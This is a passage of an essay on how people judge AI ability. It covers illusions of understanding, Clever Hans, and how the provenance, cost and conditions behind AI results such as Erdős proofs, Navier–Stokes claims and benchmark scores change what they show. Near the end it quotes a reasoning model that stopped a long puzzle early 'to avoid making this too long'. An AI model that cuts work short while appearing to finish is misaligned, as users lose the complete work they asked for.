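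These are correlations, because Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew rather than teaching them about AI. Among 401 online workers, for instance, the link between knowing less about AI and using it more remained after they controlled for general knowledge and readiness to adopt new technology. But people who learn about AI may still differ from others in ways nobody measured.

### Feeling that we understand

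People can also mark a machine down because they know little about its method, especially if they think they know how a person would do the same job. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three experiments with about 400 online workers each. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a judge, recruiter or radiologist makes a decision, or the way an algorithm makes the same one. Half gave their rating immediately. The others first had to try to explain the process in detail, which often makes people notice how little they know.

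| Decision | Person, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants on video | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing a disease from a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People initially claimed to understand the human decision-maker much better than the algorithm. After having to explain the process, they rated their understanding of the judge 2.13 points lower, but their understanding of the algorithm only 0.93 lower. The difference between the two drops was a small effect, accounting for about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in ratings in each experiment.

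Bonezzi and colleagues think we imagine how we would make a decision and assume another person makes it in much the same way. To test this, they told some people that judging a defendant's risk is easy and others that it is very hard. Those told it was easy overestimated their understanding of a judge more than their understanding of an algorithm, but those told it was hard did not. In another experiment, people who first described how they differed from a radiologist overestimated their understanding of the radiologist by 0.36 points instead of 1.06, while the result for the algorithm did not change significantly.

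These experiments measured people's confidence in their own understanding, not how intelligent they thought the decision-maker was, which is their main weakness for our purposes. But Bonezzi and colleagues also found that this illusion of understanding made people trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones. So someone may distrust a machine because nobody can explain its decision, without noticing that they couldn't explain a human's decision either.

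Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about doctors in experiments with 2,699 people. They also found that a brief explanation of how a medical algorithm works made people more willing to rely on it. This is consistent with Turing's view, since a system can become less mysterious and more trustworthy at the same time.

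People may respond more to feeling that they understand an algorithm than to the explanation itself. In Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak's *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, people who believed they could look up how an algorithm worked felt they understood it better, even if they never read the explanation. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

Actually seeing how a model works doesn't guarantee better judgement, either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people predicted flat prices with help from a computer model. Some could see how the model calculated its predictions, while others saw only the results. People who could see inside a simple model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because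 they had too much information to take in.

In none of these experiments do people rate how intelligent a system seems, learn how it works and then rate it again, as a direct test of Turing's claim would require. Such a test could adapt his chess experiment with the paper machine. Participants would watch a series of chess moves and rate the player's intelligence. Half would believe that the player was a person and half that it was a computer. The researchers would then reveal the rules that had produced every move, tell the first group that the person had only followed them, and ask everyone for a second rating. A comparison group would read something unrelated instead of the rules, in case ratings fall with time anyway.

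If Mays was right, the computer would get lower ratings from the start, whereas if Turing was right, ratings of both the person and the computer would fall after the explanation. The researchers should also ask raters how well they expect the player to do in the next game. A fall would be reasonable if the rules had revealed weaknesses, as ELIZA's did, but harder to justify if people still expected the player to do just as well.

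### When a lower rating is a mistake

Two people read the same instructions for putting up a tent. One believes that AI wrote them and rates them as less clear. If both want only to put up the tent and know that the instructions work, the lower rating is a mistake, because clarity depends on the words. The small effect of labels on judgements of colour looks like the same kind of mistake, since a label can't make a picture less colourful.

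A letter of condolence from a friend shows that they have thought about us and taken the time to write, which an identical letter from a machine does not. We may reasonably value this in addition to the words. The same goes for a poem someone writes for a wedding, but not necessarily for one that a stranger finds in an anthology. People who prefer human empathy while admitting that the AI replies are better written may just want someone's attention.

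However, the recipient's beliefs about a reply may not determine its value. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that a parent's empathy has value whether or not the child recognises it as genuine, and that therapy can help people who have a low opinion of psychologists. The paper uses this to question the assumption that only human empathy can be valuable to people. The point also affects how we read Rubin's experiments, in which AI wrote every reply. Participants who saw a human label and felt more supported were giving credit for attention they had not received. Their reaction was reasonable given the false label, but we can't assume that the people who gave lower ratings were the ones who got it wrong.

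Most experiments on labels can't tell us whether a particular reader has made a mistake or has a reasonable preference, because words like "quality" and "creativity" may refer to the text, its author or both. A better experiment would vary the maker, the attention and the purpose separately. Participants would describe a personal problem and all receive the same reply. The researchers would say that it came from one of the following:

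- a person who had read the message and written an answer
- a person who had picked a stock reply without reading the message
- an AI system that had composed an answer to the message
- an AI system that had picked a stock reply without processing the message

Some participants would rate the reply as a response to their own problem. Others would rate the same words as a sample text for training helpline volunteers, where it shouldn't matter whether anyone paid attention to the original message.

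If participants value a person's attention, they should rate the reply from the person who had read the message highest when it answers their own problem. They should rate the reply from the person who had not read it about as low as the AI replies, and the differences should disappear when they judge the sample text. If participants are marking down the machine itself, they should rate the AI replies below the human ones even when nobody had read the message, and even when the replies are training material.

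## When the way a result was found changes what it shows

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten showed visitors a horse, Clever Hans, that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans was usually right, and nobody could catch von Osten cheating. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst wrote in *Clever Hans* that thousands of spectators, including first-rate animal trainers, had watched for months without finding any regular signal.

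Pfungst found the explanation by controlling what the people around the horse knew. In one series of tests, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Neither man heard the other's number, so neither knew the sum. They then repeated each test with both men knowing it. Hans got only 3 of 31 sums right when the men didn't know the answer, but 29 of 31 when they did.

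Pfungst also varied whether Hans could see the questioner, as The Hinternet's *Horse Sense* describes, and found that the horse was relying on what he saw. Without realizing it, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof after asking a question, and raised their heads very slightly when Hans reached the number they expected. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second.

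Hans the horse got all 29 sums right, but the answers came from the questioners, much as the moves of Jones, Block's chess player, came from two grandmasters. His score gave no reason to expect him to manage a sum that nobody present had done. Pfungst's discovery lowered the estimate of his arithmetic but raised that of his eyesight, since Hans had noticed movements that professional trainers had missed.

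We can ask similar questions about an AI result. Was the answer already available to the system, and would the method work on a problem whose answer wasn't? It also matters which part of the work people did and how much the result cost, including failed attempts.

### Ten problems that were already solved

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open"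 on his site means only that he doesn't personally know of a solution.

The ten proofs were still sound, but the credit for them belonged to the mathematicians who had published them. Knowing where the proofs came from also changes what we should expect GPT-5 to do next. We would expect it to prove more theorems if it had proved ten that nobody had managed to prove for decades, but since it found ten overlooked papers, we should expect it to be good at finding others. Finding such papers is useful, and it made Bloom's list more accurate, but it is little help with a problem that nobody has solved.

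Lowering our estimate of GPT-5 was therefore reasonable here, and it had nothing to do with prejudice against machines. Someone who had admired the announcement learned from Bloom's correction that the evidence was about a different ability.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Less than a year later, Epoch AI designed a test that makes this kind of mistake much less likely. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems, all unsolved as of August 2026, that Bloom chose because he thought they were important and difficult. Epoch gave every model one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and three days per attempt. The model had to write its solution in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

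GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Finding a counterexample to one conjecture cost $218, and proving another cost $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

A model that finished training before August could not have memorised solutions that nobody had found. The previous year's mistake shows that Bloom's list can miss a published solution, and Epoch gave the models an offline collection of mathematics papers. But important problems attract attention, so a forgotten solution is much less likely for these 68 problems than for an obscure entry on the site.

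Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different arrangements of agents, which are copies of a model that can carry out a series of steps and use tools. Counting all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once. It solved the two from the original run on every attempt, six for one and four for the other. It solved each of the other three only once or twice in three or four attempts. Another 172 attempts, covering most of the remaining problems, solved none of them.

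The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. The lower prices are an estimate of what it might cost to repeat a success on a problem we already know Astra can solve. Someone who wants a new solution, and can't tell in advance which problems Astra will solve, should expect to pay closer to $44,000.

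Companies often leave out the cost of failures when they announce results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra and said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The proofs would be the same either way, but ten successes in ten attempts would justify a much more optimistic forecast of how the model would do on other problems than ten in a thousand.

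Epoch's test could also make Astra look worse than it is. A model may find a proof but fail to write it in Lean because Lean's library still lacks some results the proof relies on. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. So 3 per cent is Astra's success rate at solving these problems *and* formalising the solutions for $300 each. Even allowing for this, the result is far below Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the people who set the problems already had the answers.

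### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof describes a fluid that does this when pushed by a smooth outside force.

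OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company got its result. In the group that found it, about 10,000 agents worked at once, taking about 88 hours and using about 130 billion tokens. People also made some important decisions. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems after the system had solved the related Euler problem, and used another AI tool to collect the groups' best ideas and pass them on. The agents found the argument, but the account doesn't show that people would have gotten the same result by just giving the model the problem and waiting.

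Human mathematicians were already close, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. Whether OpenAI's system benefited from their unpublished work is disputed. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work, and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. The answer affects how much credit OpenAI's system deserves for originality, but not whether fluids can break down in the way the theorem describes.

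On 6 October, OpenAI published a larger set of 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most came from one fixed procedure and took about as much computation each as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One exception was a result about the Riemann zeta function, which people had edited to make it easier to read. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt given to a single agent.

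If that is right, the method seems much easier to repeat than the Navier–Stokes effort, so our forecast should rise. But nobody outside the company can run the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advised treating claims about single agents as "unverified" until others can repeat the results. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, but not how many prompts it took.

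OpenAI said it gave the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 families are about 9 per cent of that, but this isn't quite a success rate, because the company published only the results it considered significant enough, and one family can contain several results. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, that would be about 32 hours per published family. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians could then look for the kinds of problem the model can't solve.

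Infobae also reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. Posing a good problem is a large part of research, so the model would deserve extra credit if they are right. But a system that chooses its own questions can choose ones it is able to answer, which makes its record a worse guide to how it would do on somebody else's. Bloom picked the problems for Epoch's test without knowing which ones Astra could solve.

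OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

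Three withdrawals out of 722 papers don't give an error rate, since nobody could have read all the papers in a day. Sutherland expects most of them to be right or fixable. He is more worried about the unformalised proofs, because Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. An advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

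By the end of October, OpenAI had claimed still more. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. It also said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Other mathematicians can check the two released arguments, but for Yang–Mills they can rely only on what OpenAI and its committee say, and the committee says it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct.

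### What a machine check covers

If Lean accepts every step of a proof, it doesn't matter whether a professor, a language model or a random-number generator wrote it. This assumes that the statement at the top is the theorem people care about and that Lean has no relevant bug. The proof's origin may still matter when judging the paper that comes with it.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate the difference with a small example. Take the claim that

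x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

A bad proof wrongly factorises the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and wrongly treats both factors as non-negative. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², which can't be negative for these values of x, because x + 1 is at least zero and a square is never negative. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the bad proof and asked for a Lean version, it wrote a correct one using the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The claim is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

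They found more technical mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one place, the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, where each derivative measures how fast the previous one changes. The nearest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof is somewhat different. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean check can't show that the paper is right, though they don't say it is wrong. *Unit* (2026), a paper about checking formal proofs, draws the same lesson and suggests organising formal proofs so that readers can compare them with the written argument step by step.

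The theorem probably still holds. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI said its models may have come up with two different proofs. But mathematicians who want to learn a new technique will read the paper, not hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and they need to know that the technique works. NPR quotes the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano as saying that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans", though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

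Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. It would have accepted formal versions of the ten Erdős proofs from October 2025 without indicating that they had been published years before. A machine check therefore settles whether a theorem follows from the axioms, but we need someone who knows the literature to assign credit, and we need the system's record of failures to predict how it will do next.

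### The disputed enzyme system

In biology, the same problem can be harder to resolve. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, so similar systems attract interest.

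About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of short repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a gene for the enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory experiments, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

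The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic presented the recognition of the wider system, including the repeats and the extra protein, as new.

A few days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed even that. He said his team had been sharing their research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

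His account, if accurate, shows that the Copenhagen group made the finding earlier, but not that Claude used what they had shared. Claude could have used it only if the information had reached the agents, for example because Anthropic had trained a model on those conversations. Two teams can also find the same thing independently when they search similar data, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had separately described a comparable but distinct system. To tell which happened, we would need to know what was in the agents' training data and what they could look up during the search.

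Pfungst asked a similar question about Hans, and his solution suggests a test. Researchers could run the same agents with a model trained before the Copenhagen group started sharing its work and see whether the agents still pick out the repeats. A test on another family of enzymes that nobody had discussed with Claude would be even more informative about future discoveries.

The repeats are in the viral DNA whoever noticed them first, and any biologist with the sequences can check. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called them "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. If they prove useful for gene therapy, patients will benefit just as much whether Claude found them by itself or got a hint. But a company deciding whether to pay for another 950 agents should care a great deal whether Claude got a hint.

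### Test scores with outside help

Scores on standard tests can change for reasons like these too. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores from the day Astra came out. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once.

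Both scores are correct, and neither means that Astra had the answers beforehand. A person may also do better at a long puzzle with a well-organised notebook. The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing Astra with a rival model, because the Standard harness gives both the same help, though 99.9 per cent may be more useful to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features. It would be a mistake to credit the whole difference to the model, or to expect Astra to do as well in a product without those features.

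Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in training material, is a more serious problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its repair passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 often-failed problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

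That comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. These faults lower the scores of models that solve the problems properly, while contamination raises the scores of models that have memorised solutions. A good programmer might write a correct repair but fail a test that requires an unstated detail, such as a particular function name. A model that remembers the original repair would include that detail and pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

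A memorised repair still fixes the program, just as the ten published proofs still solved Erdős's problems. But an employer wants to know whether a model can fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and testing that requires fresh problems. Epoch expects the same difficulty with its Erdős test, since published solutions will end up in training data, so it plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training ended.

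### When learning the method raises the estimate

Learning how a result was obtained sometimes raises people's estimate of it, which would not happen if they lowered their estimates simply because an explanation had made a result less mysterious. In July 2025 OpenAI said an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* argues that the method was as interesting as the score. According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose model not trained specifically for the olympiad, and it worked for hours in ordinary language without the internet, code or mathematical software.

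The same score from a system built only for olympiad problems would also have been impressive, but like Deep Blue's victory, it would have been weaker evidence about other tasks. Because the method was general, it was more reasonable to expect progress elsewhere. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that expectation, although OpenAI used different models for them.

Meta's results from autumn 2026 are a more modest example. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems, and that they used it through an ordinary chat window. That they used an ordinary chat window raises our estimate of what other mathematicians could do with the same product. The papers are weaker evidence of what Muse Spark could do alone, because the mathematicians were co-authors and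 may have supplied some of the decisive ideas.

Favourable accounts of a method also need checking. OpenAI itself claimed that its olympiad model had no special training, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked what data the company had used, how much each problem had cost and how well the ability would transfer to other sciences. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation had earlier tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, then found that the released version did worse. The preview's score was valid, but customers who expected the same performance from the product would have been disappointed.

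## Whether people and machines are held to the same standard

An employer who found that a job applicant had copied a solution from an old journal would think less of the applicant's ability, much as people thought less of GPT-5's ability because of Bloom's correction. In cases like this, we hold people and machines to the same standard. But a common argument about AI is that we will judge "just algorithms" against human standards whatever they can do.

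People use this argument to make two points. A user may say she compares the output with what a person would have delivered, so it doesn't matter to her that an algorithm produced it. A defender of AI may complain that critics treat any mistake a person wouldn't make as proof that the machine has no ability, so no performance could satisfy these critics.

### What a person would have delivered

Suppose a shop owner needs her website in French and can either hire a translator or use a language model. If the French is equally good, it is hard to see why she should care that the model is an algorithm. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists "just autocomplete" as a misconception and suggests asking what concrete tasks a system can reliably perform, which is the right question for the shop owner.

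But reliability depends on where errors occur as well as how often. Imagine that the translator and the model each get one sentence in a hundred wrong. The translator's mistakes are mostly in difficult idioms, and she marks the ones she is unsure about. The model's mistakes are scattered, and a few drop a "not" from an easy sentence. An editor with time to check only the difficult sentences will catch most of the translator's mistakes and miss most of the model's, so the translator's work is worth more despite the equal error rates.

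The shop owner can't learn any of this from the word "algorithm". The word is still a reason to check more widely at first, because she has a lifetime's experience of how people go wrong and much less of how language models do. Once she has a record of the model's mistakes on work like hers, the label adds very little to what she knows.

The answer also depends on which people the machine is compared with. In a 2023 experiment, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit and put them to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, compared with 22 per cent of the doctors'. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, thinks the mediocrity of the human answers in such studies is often more striking than the competence of the AI. Doctors answering strangers on a forum are a sensible comparison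 for someone whose only alternative to ChatGPT is the forum, but a poor one for someone deciding whether to cancel a doctor's appointment.

### When no performance is enough

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) criticizes prominent linguists for judging language models by "theory-laden standards". These linguists want evidence of "deep structure" or "grounded meaning", which their own theories say language requires. A machine can't meet these requirements just by using language well.

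Denying that a machine understands, however well it performs, isn't necessarily a double standard. Searle held that no performance could prove understanding, and he applied the same rule to a person following instructions in a room. But a critic who takes this position can't also cite a machine's mistakes as evidence that it doesn't understand, because he thinks even perfect answers wouldn't settle the question.

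Critics who cite a machine's mistakes as evidence that it lacks an ability have to give some weight to its successes too. Suppose we think there is an even chance that it has the ability, and we expect it to fail a certain test 20 per cent of the time if it does and 80 per cent if it doesn't. A failure should then lower our confidence from 50 to 20 per cent, and a pass should raise it to 80. Someone who lowers their confidence after a failure but doesn't raise it after a pass isn't treating the test as evidence.

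### Competence and performance

Even a bizarre mistake may reveal little about what a system can do. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020), a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, discusses image-recognition networks that mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough and a honeycomb-patterned umbrella for a chain-link fence. Many researchers concluded that these networks process images quite differently from people, but Firestone thought this conclusion was often too quick. Psychologists who study infants and animals use a distinction from linguistics between competence (here, what a creature knows) and performance (what it does in a test).

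Babies drop their favourite toys, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. Psychologists therefore tested them with puppet shows. Infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the unsupported objects to fall.

Making a test fairer can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the language's grammar, so his vocal tract could not have been the only obstacle.

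Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons with machines "species-fair", each with an example from image recognition:

- **Limit machines like people.** Tiny changes to a picture that people can't see may make a network call a cat a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly also tended to say "dog".
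- **Limit people like machines.** Some networks label patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". These networks have to pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each a suitable version of the task.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture down to a certain size, then suddenly can't. Networks seemed to get worse gradually instead, but researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit networks, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

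One difference between people and networks remained. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes in a picture were the same, which people find trivial, and all nine stayed at or near chance. A lack of labels could not explain the failure, since the task needed only "same" and "different", and sharper eyesight could not explain why people did better. Firestone reasonably took this as a sign that the networks lacked the underlying competence. In 2021, however, Christina Funke and colleagues reported that a larger network could learn such tasks, though it did worse with fewer training examples. The failure of the nine networks therefore did not reflect a limit of networks in general.

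### The idealised human

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) accuses critics of "anthropofabulation", a bias that combines a definition of an ability based on people with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. We imagine that our decisions are rational and that we know our real reasons for them, although a great deal of psychology suggests otherwise. Buckner also describes something like the AI effect, and warns that critics may demand more of machines than people can manage.

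Buckner's most detailed example is the complaint that networks need far too much data. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo trained on about 160,000 recorded human games and then played over 100 million against versions of itself. Its opponent Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, can't have played more than 50,000 games in his life. Critics also point out that a person can learn to recognise a new handwritten character from a single example.

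Buckner replies that we undercount the examples people learn from. A baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles. At ten to twelve images a second, that is 6,000 to 7,200 images, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. He thinks it might be fair to count tens of thousands of examples instead of one. An adult who learns a new character at a glance has also spent years reading and writing other characters. Critics who count this as one example leave out those years, but they include all the earlier training for the network.

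The reply about handwriting is convincing. The figure for the toy is much less certain, because successive images of the same toy are nearly identical, and Buckner admits it is hard to know what to count. For Go, Lee would have had to learn from each of his games about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's 100 million games. Buckner thinks the brain can replay an experience thousands of times, but nobody has shown that a replayed game teaches as much as a new one. He makes a good case that the comparison was careless, but he hasn't established that people and networks need similar amounts of data.

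### Nested sentences

A study of grammar shows how much test conditions can matter. In the sentence "The boys that the teacher near the windows calls are late," the verb "calls" has to agree with "teacher", although "windows" is closer, and "are" has to agree with "boys", eight words earlier. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled agreement in difficult nested sentences better than language models did, which looked like evidence that the models lacked a central part of human grammar.

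*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study by Andrew Lampinen, who noticed that people and language models had been tested under different conditions. The people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback before they started, while the models had been given the sentences with no explanation of the task. When Lampinen gave the models a short prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people.

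The examples probably showed the models what kind of answer to give, rather than teaching them grammar they had lacked. A few sentences in a prompt could hardly teach a rule of English to a system that hadn't learned it from an enormous amount of text. When Lampinen reanalysed the human results, he also found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. If so, the apparent human advantage depended on practice that only the humans had received.

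### Excuses that can be tested

Millière and Rathkopf, both philosophers, use Lampinen's study to illustrate a bias they call "auxiliary oversight". This is the tendency to assume that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack it, when something else may have caused the failure. They describe three such causes:

1. The test may demand an additional skill. Asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English, a model may give the wrong answer even though it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. Judging grammar aloud is a different skill from following it.
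2. The model may not have enough room to work. Many models fail a problem when they must answer at once but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps, like a student who needs pen and paper.
3. Another process inside the model may get in the way, as memorised answers did in the modular-addition network while its general method was already in place.

Their other bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to deny that a model is really competent on the grounds that it gets its answers differently from people. Block rejected this too when he defended his Martians. Millière and Rathkopf think a method should count if it is general and flexible, which excludes a giant table of sums but not an unfamiliar way of adding. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, since we know those best, but they don't think a machine must match them in every detail.

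A defender can explain away any failure by blaming an outside cause. For example, Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abe, what does mno become?" (the answer is mnq). Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb's group replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar order, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. That might be a fair excuse, but it might just redescribe the failure, because people also have to keep track of positions to solve the puzzle.

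We can test whether an obstacle explains a model's failure by removing the obstacle. For example, letting a model use a program to count would show whether counting was why it failed the rearranged puzzles. Lampinen's claim passed a test of this kind, since the models improved when he supplied the missing instructions.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent evidence on the critics' side is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

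The models did well on small puzzles but solved almost none of the larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, this failure began at seven or eight discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution method made almost no difference.

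A sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that a solver has reached the limit of its ability. Someone with an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each move right will complete 31 moves without a mistake about 73 per cent of the time, 255 moves about 8 per cent of the time, and 1,023 moves almost never. But another Apple result is harder to explain this way. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs, yet went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the same 1,023 moves as the one for ten, so a solver following the standard method should find the opening no harder.

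Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, blamed the design of the tests. One objection, that Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on unsolvable puzzles against the models, was clearly right. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a boat, and if the boat holds only three people, there is no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version, and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

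Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. He estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write, and Claude could write 64,000 tokens. That is enough for twelve discs, which need about 41,000, but not for thirteen, which need about 82,000. Eight discs need only about 2,600. Lawsen therefore suggests that models stop early by choice, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list but not a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs the first mistake typically came at around move 40.

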